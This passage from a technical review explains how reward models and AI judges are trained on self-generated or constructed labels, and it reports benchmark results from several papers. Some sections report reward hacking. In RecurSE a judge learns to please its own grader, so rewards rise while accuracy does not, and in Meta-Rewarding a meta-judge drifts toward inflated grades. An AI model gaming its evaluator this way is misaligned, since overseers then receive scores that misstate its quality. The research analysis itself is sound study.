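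Two experiments that need little compute would help settle the choice for reward models. The first would use the second-lowest of 64 responses as the rejected one. For normal scores, that response lies almost exactly at $\mu-2\sigma$, and with a pointwise teacher this would take no extra compute. The second would compare values of N at the same sampling budget. West-of-N makes one pair from each pool, so 64 responses could supply either one pair at N = 64 or four pairs at N = 16, where the scorer in the normal-error example already labels 99% of pairs correctly.

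## How do self-taught evaluators train a judge without human labels?

RLCD prompts for one good response and one bad one, so a scorer's mistakes can't affect its labels. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) also labels pairs by how the responses were produced, but it uses them to train a judge and gets the worse response without asking for a bad one.

Training a judge requires both labels and examples of written reasoning that end in the right verdict. Most collections of human comparisons lack this reasoning, so the method first constructs a label and then looks for written reasoning that ends in that verdict.

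### How the training works

Wang and colleagues, at Meta, trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Their prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, sorted the requests by topic, and the team kept the 20,582 that it classed as reasoning. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Mixtral answers the request in the normal way. This is the better response.
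2. Mixtral rewrites the request into a closely related one with a different meaning, and writes a good answer to the rewritten request. That answer serves as the worse response to the original request.
3. The current judge sees the original request and both responses, in random order, and writes up to 15 separate judgments, each with reasoning and a verdict.
4. The developer discards every judgment whose verdict contradicts the constructed label and keeps one of the others at random. If all of them contradict it, the pair drops out for this round.
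5. A fresh copy of Llama trains on the judgments that remain, with equal numbers of "A is better" and "B is better". It learns to write the judgments, not the responses.
6. The new judge goes back to step 3.

Suppose the request is "How do I repair a crack in a guitar's neck?" Mixtral might change it to "How do I stop a guitar's neck from cracking?" and write sound advice about humidity and string tension. The advice is clear and accurate, so a judge has to notice that it answers a different question and doesn't help someone whose guitar is already cracked.

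A self-taught evaluator sees only two responses to a request and samples up to 15 written judgments of that pair, whereas West-of-N samples the responses themselves. The evaluator's verdicts determine which judgments are kept and whether the pair is kept, but they can't change which response is labeled better.

Sampling several judgments per pair lets the judge learn from pairs it usually gets wrong. If it picks the right response only 20% of the time, the chance of at least one correct judgment in 15 attempts is $1 - 0.8^{15}$, or 96%. The pair then enters the training data with the right verdict. If the judge had labelled the pair by majority vote, the verdict would almost certainly have been wrong.

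Each round starts from the original Llama rather than the previous judge, which was trained on poorer judgments. Only the previous judge's selected judgments carry over, as training data. As the judge improves, it finds correct judgments for more pairs, which enlarges the training set.

### Five rounds of results

The judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five rounds. The other two tests in the table use human preferences. HelpSteer2 is a dataset of rated responses, and the MT-Bench figure is the share of non-tied human verdicts that the judge agreed with.

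| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench, difficult chat | RewardBench, reasoning | HelpSteer2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 58.9 | 78.5 | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 82.6 | 68.4 | 79.0 |
| Round 2 | 86.0 | 75.4 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 78.7 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 70.8 | 78.9 |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 77.5 |
| Round 5 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 81.0 | 71.0 | 78.9 |

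Self-training improved the judge by 12.9 points on RewardBench, 5.5 on HelpSteer2 and 1.1 on MT-Bench. MT-Bench may leave little room to improve, since even GPT-4 agreed with people only 79.1% of the time. But that doesn't explain the smaller gain on HelpSteer2, where there is plenty of room.

About two-thirds of the RewardBench gain came in round one, when Mixtral generated the judgments as well as the responses. Llama generated the judgments from round two onwards. The first round is therefore closer to learning from another model than to self-teaching, and Llama's own judgments added the remaining 4.4 points.

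Wang and colleagues also ran one round with other combinations of writer and judge. RewardBench accuracy was 83.9% when Mixtral wrote both the responses and the judgments, compared with 81.4% when Llama wrote both and 80.0% when Llama judged Mixtral's responses. The method therefore works with a single model, though the gain falls from 8.5 points to 6.0. The five-round results all depend on Mixtral's pairs.

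Self-Taught Evaluators also applies the same procedure to human labels, using HelpSteer2's training set of about 10,000 annotated comparisons. After one round, the judge trained on human labels scored 85.6% on RewardBench, against 83.9% for the self-taught judge. It then improved more slowly and levelled off at 87.0% in round three. On the reasoning category it reached 87.8%, while the self-taught judge never passed 83.9%. On difficult chat questions, the self-taught judge finished at 84.2% and the human-label judge at 77.2%.

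The same human labels, from HelpSteer2, gave a better result when Nvidia used them to train an ordinary reward model from Llama 3 70B. It scored 88.8%, slightly above the self-taught judge's 88.7% with a majority vote over 32 judgments. So constructed pairs can replace about 10,000 human comparisons on this benchmark, but they don't clearly beat them. After one round, judges trained on the best mixtures of the two kinds of data scored 85.8%, only 0.2 points more than a judge trained on the human labels alone.

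The round-five judge still favoured whichever response came second, despite training on balanced data. It scored 91.1% when the better response came second and 85.5% when it came first.

### What a constructed label can teach

The altered request teaches a judge to detect when a polished answer misses the question. The results by category fit this well. Scores on difficult chat questions rose by 25.3 points, far more than scores on any other skill the pairs might have been expected to teach. Much of that category comes from LLMBar, a test of instruction-following that measures almost exactly what the judge was trained to do. Many of its pairs set an answer to the request against an answer to a similar but different request.

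Reasoning accuracy improved by only 2.5 points overall and fell slightly after round three, although every training request came from the reasoning category. A judge can recognise an answer to the wrong question without checking its reasoning. Wang and colleagues also tried building pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and labelled a response worse if its final answer was wrong. After one round with these pairs, reasoning accuracy rose to 83.0%, compared with 81.6% from the altered requests, while accuracy on difficult chat questions stayed at 58.8%.

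The rise in the safety score from 69.2% to 91.5% is harder to explain, because no pairs were designed for safety. Practice in judging may have drawn out knowledge that Llama already had, since a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests presumably knows something about what makes a response harmful. But with a version of the data in which Llama judged Mixtral's responses, the score reached only 72.8% after one round, and Wang and colleagues don't say why.

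How the worse response is produced also matters. In an ablation, the model wrote a deliberately bad answer to the original request instead of a good answer to an altered one. One round of training then gave 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% for the original method. A likely reason is that a judge can spot a deliberately bad answer from surface signs, since it may be curt, rambling or obviously false. A good answer to an altered request is as fluent as the better response, so the judge has to compare it with the original request.

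The label can also be wrong. In a sample that Wang and colleagues print, a user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both responses calculate 35%, with the same formula and nearly the same wording. The altered request evidently meant much the same as the original, so the response to it was equally good. The judgment still rates one response better for using the phrase "percentage difference" where the other uses "percentage calculation".

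The filter in step 4 doesn't reliably catch such cases. A judge that picks at random between two equally good responses has a 99.997% chance of matching any label at least once in 15 attempts. If the label is wrong and the judge agrees with it only one time in ten, the pair still passes the filter 79% of the time. The developer then trains the judge on a judgment that favored the wrong response. Fewer attempts per pair would keep out more of these errors, but would also exclude more of the difficult, correctly labelled pairs that would teach the judge the most.

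*BabelJudge* (2026), which tests judges in many languages on deliberately damaged copies of good answers, states that the label is valid as long as the damage lowers the quality. Whoever writes the prompt or chooses the damage decides what "lower quality" means. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, it means missing the point of the request. Those pairs don't directly teach the judge whether people prefer short or long answers, or cautious or frank ones, so it relies on whatever preferences it had before. Every label therefore reflects the designer's view of what makes an answer bad, although it is free of a scorer's bias.

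### Altered details in descriptions of images

Wang and colleagues tested the method only on a 70-billion-parameter model and warned that it needs a capable starting model. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, applied a similar procedure to an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model (VLM), a version of Llama 3.2 that accepts both images and text. This model wrote the responses, made worse versions of them and judged them all itself, whereas Wang and colleagues had also used Mixtral.

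They labelled the pairs in two ways. For captions and other long answers, they prompted the model to insert errors while keeping the style and length. For instance, a description of a downtown area with glass towers of 40 to 50 storeys became one of a suburb with brick buildings of 10 to 15 storeys. They labelled the original as better because, although it may contain errors, the altered version should contain more.

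Changing details doesn't work for short answers such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. For these, Lin and colleagues sampled 16 answers and labeled the most common one as better and a random different one as worse. The most common answer had to appear at least five times. Because the label comes from the model's own vote, if the model usually miscounts the chairs in a photograph the same way, the wrong number is labeled the better response.

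The filter for bad judgments is stricter than in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. The judge compares each pair in both orders and must choose correctly both times, which filters out judgments from a judge that always prefers the first response. The share of data that passed rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round.

Accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test for judges of image tasks, rose from 38.3% to 53.8% in four rounds, with a dip in the third. On the larger Multimodal RewardBench, it rose from 49.9% to 53.9%. Guessing between two responses should score 50%, so the judge went from worse than chance to slightly better. After four rounds, it was about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on VL-RewardBench (53.6%) and behind GPT-4o (62.4%). These comparisons make the judge look somewhat better than it is, because Lin and colleagues decided when to stop training by watching scores on the same two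 benchmarks.

The gains in each category again depended on how the training pairs were built. Detection of hallucinations, where a response describes things that are not in the image, improved from 30.4% to 51.4%. Safety rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%. Lin and colleagues point out that they never prompted the model for toxic or biased responses, so the judge had no such pairs to train on. Safety improved much more in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, which suggests that transfer to untrained categories depends on the starting model's existing knowledge.

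Surprisingly, the judge did worse when Lin and colleagues built the short-answer pairs from the datasets' answer keys. Pairs based on the model's vote gave results 8.6% better on average for reasoning and 9.5% better for questions about images. Part of the advantage came from quantity, since more of the voted pairs passed the filter, but using the same number of each only narrowed the gap. Lin and colleagues suspect that a judge can pick the correct answer for a bad reason, which would make the correct label less useful for training. They show an example in which the judge rewards style and overlooks a transcription error. This would happen most on questions the model can't answer, and requiring a common answer removes many of those.

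### Labels from the model's own verdicts

Constructed pairs cover only the contrasts that someone has thought of. The judge can instead label any pair of responses itself, but then it trains on its own verdicts, a circularity that constructed pairs avoid. Two recent methods take this approach and try to control the resulting errors.

*GRAM-R²*, from Northeastern University in China and Tencent, separates the verdict from the reasons. The reward model picks the better of two responses, and a second model then writes an explanation for that choice. This explainer learned from 40,500 comparisons in which human annotators had written out their feedback. It drafts four explanations for each pair, and the developer keeps the one with the highest value of

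$$-\frac{\log \pi(z \mid s, l)}{\log \pi(z)},$$

where $z$ is the explanation, $s$ the prompt with its two responses, and $l$ the label. An explanation with a log-probability of −100 by itself and −50 once the explainer has seen the pair scores −0.5. A stock phrase that goes only from −60 to −50 scores −0.83 and loses. The formula favours explanations that are specific to the pair, but it doesn't test whether the label is right. Given a wrong label, the explainer will look for specific reasons to support it.

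The method therefore has to guard against wrong labels earlier. The reward model judges each pair several times and takes the majority verdict. Each round keeps only the 500,000 examples with the most confident verdicts out of 750,000 unlabelled ones, and simple rules remove malformed or overlong explanations. Keeping 300,000 or 700,000 examples gave worse results.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the finished model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can spot subtle errors without being swayed by style. A model trained on the same million labelled comparisons, but without explanations or unlabelled data, scored 79.2%. Little of this 6.5-point gain seems to come from the self-assigned labels, since a variant that self-trained on them without explanations scored 80.4%. The score rose to 84.1% when the reward model wrote its own explanations, and using a separate explainer added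 the remaining 1.6 points.

This pipeline uses both human-labelled comparisons and annotators' written feedback. The 79.2% baseline did not use the written feedback, which appears to help. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 labelled comparisons, explanations from the trained explainer led to 74.3% on RM-Bench, compared with 64.7% for explanations from GPT-4o, which was only prompted.

*ConsistRM*, from Baidu, trains a judge by reinforcement learning and rewards it for agreeing with itself over time. For each pair, the judge gives eight verdicts $y_j$, each −1 if it prefers the first response and +1 if it prefers the second. The new label combines their average with the average of the labels that the pair received earlier in training:

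$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\tfrac{1}{8}\textstyle\sum_j y_j + \text{average of past labels}\Big).$$

If five of the eight verdicts favour the first response, their average is −0.25. If three of four past labels favoured the second, their average is +0.5. The sum is positive, so the new label favours the second response, even though most of the current verdicts favour the first. When the sum is zero, the pair has no effect on training. Verdicts that match the label receive a reward of 1, and the others receive −1. A bonus of 0.1 goes to matching verdicts whose written reasoning most resembles that of the other attempts.

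The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, in per cent.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Majority of current verdicts | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Current verdicts and memory | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Current verdicts, memory and bonus | 71.0 | 73.5 |

For the 8B model, labels from memory were about as useful as human labels, and adding the bonus for similar reasoning made the judge better than one trained on human labels. But the bonus depends on good labels. Without the memory, the judge scored 70.4%, below both the untrained model and plain majority voting. Rewarding similar reasoning seems to do harm when the judge often repeats the same wrong reasoning.

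During training, the share of self-assigned labels that matched the human ones rose from 80% to 91.5%. The judge never trained directly on the human labels, but the developers used them to filter its data. They removed every pair on which all eight of the untrained model's verdicts matched the human label, which concentrates training on pairs that are harder for the model. A developer with no human labels couldn't do this filtering.

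The hardest pairs are also the ones a judge evaluates least reliably. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a small model revised corrupted answers once with a user's feedback and once without, and a larger model judged which revision was better. The larger model chose the revision made with feedback 87.7% of the time when it could correct the answer itself, and 72.2% when it could not. Voting over repeated verdicts helps little if the model lacks the knowledge to tell the responses apart.

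### Newer work on both sides

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang et al., 2026) goes further than *ConsistRM* and uses no label for the pair. The judge checks a response against a list of criteria and writes its reasoning, with a YES or NO for each criterion. A copy of the same model then grades the reasoning from 0 to 4, and that grade is the reward. The copy updates after every training step, so the grader changes along with the judge.

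The obvious danger is that the judge learns to please its copy. This happened when the copy also answered in YES and NO. Training made the word YES more likely in both roles, and the rewards rose while accuracy did not. Switching the copy to a numerical grade closed that shortcut, though Liu and colleagues don't claim that it closes all of them. They also use 100 human-checked prompts to decide when to stop, by tracking

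$$V = \frac{A + 2(1 - e)}{3},$$

where $A$ is the judge's accuracy and $e$ the average error of the copy's grades, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The error counts twice because training compares grades with one another, and both grades in a comparison can be off. Late in training, accuracy on these prompts kept climbing while the grades became less reliable, so accuracy alone would have suggested carrying on too long.

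Accuracy on human-checked validation prompts rose by 12.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 5.2 for Gemma-4-E4B and 3.9 for Qwen3.6-27B. These gains are probably slightly inflated, because validation prompts were also used to choose when to stop training, but the judges also improved on separate benchmarks.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, return to labels by construction. They considered pairing a judge's highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as Self-Rewarding Language Models do, and rejected the idea because it risks reinforcing the judge's own biases. Their system has one model that sets tasks (the Challenger), one that answers them (the Solver) and a reward model that scores the answers, which they call the Judge. The reward model trains on two kinds of pair:

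- The Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver trains to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than the Solver's answer in one go, because the subtasks are easier to get right.

The earlier constructions damage a response or answer the wrong question, which produces something worse than the model's normal output, so the judge learns nothing about answers better than that. Breaking a task into parts and assembling the results can produce an answer above the Solver's usual standard. The reward model then learns to recognise such an answer before the Solver can write it unaided.

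Either kind of label can be wrong. The Solver and the Challenger begin as the same model, so their answers may differ little in the early rounds. An assembled answer can repeat itself or fail to connect its parts. Chu and colleagues use both kinds of pair because they consider them reliable at different stages of training. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, had already been trained on a large collection of preferences built up from human annotations. The "zero data" in the method's full title refers to the training after that.

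## What happens when the policy and its scorer are retrained in turn?

Researchers usually improve a scorer in order to improve a policy. But once the policy trains against the new scorer, the scorer's training data goes out of date again. Several research groups have therefore retrained both in turn, starting each round from the results of the last. The second round of West-of-N was a short version of this loop, with mixed results.

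### One model in both roles

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, made the policy its own judge. They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The grading examples came from prompts for which people had ranked several answers. An earlier version of the model wrote the grades, and the team kept those that reproduced the human ranking. Each round then has five steps:

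1. A separate Llama 2 chat model, which never changes, writes new prompts.
2. The model in training samples four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every response out of five, with written reasons. It does this three times and averages the scores.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form a pair. Prompts on which all the scores are equal drop out.
5. The model trains on the pairs by DPO and goes back to step 2.

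Under the grading instructions, the model awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before any training on grading, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when it used these instructions, but on only 26.6% when the instructions described five levels of quality instead.

| | Before the loop | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
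| Agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average response length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but the responses also grew to 2.3 times their original length. GPT-4 chose the winners, and language-model evaluators tend to favour longer answers, so length probably explains part of the rise. Yuan and colleagues raise this possibility. In their own blind comparison of responses to 50 prompts, later versions beat the starting model more often than earlier versions did. Mathematics and logical reasoning didn't improve. Accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%, and the team concluded that the loop mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

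Judging improved much less than writing. The human-based grading examples had raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% before the loop began, and two rounds of self-training added only 3 points. The test set contains roughly 500 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points and the gain is uncertain. No pair in the loop trains the model to grade directly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became a better judge because it became better at following instructions in general.

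The loop also relied on a different company's model, Claude 2, which compared successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model being trained) to determine when each round should end.

### Training the judge on its own judgments

If the judge stays much the same while the policy improves, its feedback will eventually stop helping the policy improve further. Wu, Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) by giving the model a third role. As a "meta-judge", it compares two of its own judgments of a response and picks the one that better applies the grading instructions.

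"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" starts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and uses 5,000 prompts per round. The model writes seven responses to each prompt and 11 judgments of each response, each with a grade. For every prompt, the method selects the response whose grades vary most, since the model's grading is least consistent there. The same model then acts as a meta-judge and compares all 55 pairs of judgments of that response, in both orders. A Bradley–Terry fit converts the results into a score for each judgment, and the highest- and lowest-scoring judgments become a training pair. The model trains on these pairs together with the usual pairs of responses.

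Wu and colleagues also changed how the loop picks responses, to stop them from growing longer. The preferred response is the shortest one in a band near the top score, and the rejected response is the longest one in a band near the bottom. If a prompt's scores run from 3 to 5 and each band covers 40% of the range, any response that scores 4.2 or more can be preferred, and any that scores 3.8 or less can be rejected. Wu and colleagues set the width of the bands by hand, from zero in the first round to 40% in the fourth. Average length stayed near 2,000 characters throughout.

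The table compares this method with a self-rewarding loop that also controlled length but did not train on judgments. All figures are percentages, and the win rates are length-adjusted rates from AlpacaEval 2.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, with judgment training | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Win rate, without | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
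| Agreement with human rankings, with judgment training | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Agreement with human rankings, without | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |

Both policies improved a great deal, so the loop still helped when length was controlled. Judgment training added 3.9 points by the end, which is less than two standard errors of the difference with 805 questions. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions, the final scores were 29.1% with judgment training and 27.3% without it, which is also within the margin of error.

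It's less clear that the judge improved. Its agreement with human rankings rose in round two, then fell back to its starting level. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's responses had by then drifted away from the human-written ones in the test, so they also asked GPT-4 to judge responses from the original Llama model. When each judge picked its own best and worst of seven responses, GPT-4 agreed with 64.5% of the choices after judgment training and 64.4% without it. On a fixed set of 170 pairs, agreement was 57.4% with judgment training and 53.0% without it, but the standard error of each figure is nearly 4 points. The policy may have written better responses for some reason other than better judging.

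The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. It preferred the judgment with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. As a result, the judge learned to give higher grades, and its average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones. When two judgments gave the same grade, the meta-judge's preference for whichever came first rose from 48% to 88%. Wu and colleagues stopped training on judgments after round two and used only pairs of responses in the last two rounds.

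Adding a level of judging brings in no new information if the same model is used at every level. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists biases shared between models as one of the unsolved problems.

### Softening labels that successive models dispute

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, accept that some self-assigned labels will be wrong and try to limit the damage. Their models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they found that models of this size graded responses badly when prompted. They therefore rank responses by how much more likely DPO has made them:

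$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_0$ the initial one. The current model and its predecessor both rank five responses to each prompt. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of pairs that the two put in the same order, averaged over all the prompts. DPO then trains on the best and worst responses with the label softened:

$$C \cdot \mathcal{L}(y_+ \succ y_-) + (1-C)\cdot \mathcal{L}(y_- \succ y_+).$$

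If the two models agree on eight of every ten pairs, $C$ is 0.8. The training target is then an 80% preference for the top-ranked response, so a model that is already more confident becomes less so. The method uses one value of $C$ for a whole round, so it softens the target for clear pairs as much as for close ones.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of questions with definite answers, for Llama 3 8B, in per cent.

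| Rounds of preference training | Without softening | *CREAM* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| 5 | 68.6 | 82.7 |

Without softening, the model peaked after one round and then collapsed. Llama 2 7B collapsed sooner, falling from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while *CREAM* kept it at 50.5%. An outside reward model with access to the correct answers raised Llama 2 to 59.4%, so better labels could have helped much more.

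Unstable preference labels help to explain the collapse. In the loop without softening, the first two models chose the same best and worst responses for only 3% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected from two random rankings of five responses. The best-worst pairs therefore carried almost no stable preference for the model to learn, yet DPO treated each label as certain. Under *CREAM*, agreement was 19% at first and 59% a round later.

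Much of the benefit seems to come from softening itself rather than from measuring consistency. With a value of $C$ that Wang and colleagues set by hand, Llama 2 reached 50.0% after two rounds, nearly as high as with the measured value. The measured value had a clearer advantage for Llama 3, at 83.4% against 81.3%. It is unclear why one table gives the average consistency in the first round as 0.39 and another gives it as 0.73. A rate of 0.39 would mean that training slightly favoured the response that the model had ranked last.

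These results do not contradict those of Yuan and colleagues, who used a model ten times larger, a prompted judge and two rounds. But these results suggest that two rounds are too few to tell whether a self-rewarding loop is stable.

### Consistent with what?

Checking whether successive models agree, like checking against the stored labels in *ConsistRM*, cannot reveal an error that recurs in every round. Retraining the policy and scorer in turn also tends to make successive models agree.

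Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified loop in which the reward is the model's own log-probability for a response. They measure how decided a model is by

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the response that the model considers most likely. If the model gives its favourite response a probability of 1% on every prompt, κ is 100. At 50%, κ is 2. When κ is large compared with the number of training examples, a single round can fail whatever algorithm the developer uses. Over several rounds, however, the influence of the starting value shrinks exponentially, so even an undecided model can settle down.

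"Failure" here means that the model still gives its most probable response a probability of one half or less, even if that response is wrong or people would dislike it. Under the KL-penalised objective with a penalty coefficient of 1, each round of this loop squares every probability and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% and the only alternative 40%. The split becomes 69 to 31 after one round, 84 to 16 after two, and 96 to 4 after three. The same thing happens if the 60% answer is wrong. The theory explains why such loops can help a model that usually gives the right answer the highest probability, and why the model becomes confident either way.

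As a loop converges, the responses in each pair also become more alike. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score the preferred and rejected responses in a self-rewarding loop with Llama 3.1 8B. The average gap between the scores shrank to a ninth of its original size over four rounds. When the two responses are nearly identical, the changes that DPO makes to their probabilities almost cancel, and the model learns little.

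One remedy is to take the two responses in each pair from different versions of the model. The current model and the initial one write seven responses each, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected response. The developer then trains a temporary "future" model on the resulting pairs. The future model's best response becomes the preferred one if it scores higher than the current model's best. Two rounds of this took about as much compute as four ordinary rounds and gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 29.4%, against 19.7% for the ordinary loop. Many of the rejected responses were off-policy, which weakened DPO in other experiments, but the added contrast between preferred and rejected responses evidently mattered more here.

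### Mutual-Taught: the newer policy's response counts as better

In the temporal method, the judge still decides which response in a pair is better. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead labels the newer policy's response as better. If training has improved the policy, its new responses should be better than its old ones, and the reward model can learn from that difference without anyone comparing the responses.

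The policy and the reward model are separate here. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the reward model was FsfairX, one of the most accurate of its size on RewardBench. The prompts came from UltraFeedback. The method alternates between the two models:

1. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The policy trains by DPO on a pair made of the shortest response with an above-average score and the response with the lowest score.
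2. The developer saves a checkpoint every 50 steps. On 2,000 fixed prompts, the reward model compares each checkpoint's response with the old policy's. The checkpoint with the highest win rate becomes the new policy. If no checkpoint reaches 60%, the process stops.
3. The old and new policies each write a response to a further set of prompts. The new policy's response gets the label "better".
4. A filter drops the pairs on which the reward model strongly disagrees with that label.
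5. The reward model trains on the remaining pairs, mixed with pairs from step 1.

The filter's threshold is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for the old policy's responses. If that is 2 points, the filter drops a pair whose new response scores 3 points lower than the old one, but keeps a pair whose new response scores only 1 point lower, with the new response still labelled better.

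The most instructive pairs are those where the reward model's scores mildly contradict the label, which favors the new response. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair produces a correction of 0.73 if the reward model scores the old response 1 point higher, but only 0.05 if it scores the new response 3 points higher. When a reward model labels its own pairs, the labels never contradict its scores. However, many of the contradicting labels may be wrong. In one of the team's experiments, the selected policies had win rates between 58% and 67%, so the reward model disagreed with the label on at least a third of prompts before filtering, and some of those new responses must have been worse than the old ones.

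In step 5, training always restarts from the original reward model to avoid overfitting to prompts that recur. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gives another reason to restart: traits that grew stronger over repeated rounds of DPO no longer did so when each round began from the initial model.

The stopping rule worked in the one run that tested it. Shi and colleagues split the policy's prompts into four parts and trained for four rounds.

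| Round | Win rate over the previous policy, by the reward model | Length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5 | 34.7 |
| 2 | 67.3 | 41.0 |
| 3 | 65.1 | 44.9 |
| 4 | 57.7 | 40.3 |

A threshold of 60% rejects the fourth policy, which was in fact worse than the third. The team chose that threshold with the first round's 63.5% win rate in mind, and any value between 57.7% and 63.5% would have given the same result. The rule filters out a policy that has stopped improving by the reward model's measure, but not one that has learned to exploit the reward model, since such a policy would have a high win rate. That is why Nie and colleagues treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, whereas Mutual-Taught always takes the checkpoint with the highest win rate.

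### What both models gained

The main experiment updated the policy twice. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 38.4% and then to 54.1%, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 20.6% to 38.4%. Three rounds of DPO with the same reward model, kept fixed, reached 47.2% and 34.7%, even though the policy trained on 50% more prompts. Updating the reward model therefore seems to add about 7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and nearly 4 on Arena-Hard. Some of that gain may come from the choice of checkpoint, which helped the policy in a separate ablation.

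The reward model's RewardBench scores, in per cent, show an uneven gain:

| Reward model | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| After one update | 98.3 | 63.9 | 85.1 | 95.8 | 85.8 |
| After two updates | 98.2 | 66.3 | 87.8 | 95.7 | 87.0 |

The average rose by 2.3 points, all of it from reasoning, because the changes in the other three categories cancel out. Shi and colleagues explain that the policy was already good at reasoning, so its responses made better training pairs there. That is hard to reconcile with the fall in the policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.2% to 70.7%. For school mathematics, at least, the newer policy's answers were probably worse on average, so something other than correct labels may have raised the reasoning score.

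The updated reward models also improved a policy that had contributed nothing to their training. Shi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with one round of DPO using each version of the reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% after one update and 46.8% after two. The total gain of 4.8 points is about two standard errors. If the gain is real, what the reward model learned was not specific to one Llama policy, although its training prompts came from the same dataset that Mistral used.

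### Are the scorer's own labels enough?

Mutual-Taught trains the reward model on two kinds of pairs and tests each kind alone in an ablation. The first kind comes from step 1, where the original reward model labelled the original policy's responses. The second comes from step 3, where the newer policy's response counts as better.

| Data for the reward model | Reward model's accuracy | Next policy's win rates |
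|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | Improved | Highest |
| Only pairs that the reward model labelled | About level | Lower by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard |
| Only pairs labelled by the order of the policies | Slightly lower | Lower, but by less |

The second row is a direct test of a reward model trained on its own labels. Subtracting the drops from the main results gives about 47.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 34.9% on Arena-Hard, compared with 47.2% and 34.7% when the reward model was never changed. On this evidence, retraining on self-labelled pairs did not measurably improve the next policy.

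The Bradley–Terry arithmetic predicts Shi and colleagues' result for this set-up. The reward model that labelled the pairs was also the starting point for the one that trained on them, both were pointwise, and the training data included no human comparisons. West-of-N used a pairwise teacher, included human comparisons, and took the best and worst of 64 responses. Shi and colleagues used five responses and often passed over the best one in favour of a shorter one. Their result therefore counts against the simplest form of self-training more than against West-of-N.

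The ablation also changes both the source of the labels and the responses being compared. The self-labelled pairs contain only the original policy's responses, while the other pairs include the updated policy's. Fresher responses could therefore explain part of the difference. A second experiment comes closer to separating the two explanations by keeping the pairs of old and new responses but using the reward model's scores to choose the better one. The resulting reward model scored slightly higher on RewardBench than one trained with the usual labels and filter, but the policy did worse on AlpacaEval 2. Since the responses came from the same two policies, the source of the labels probably matters too.

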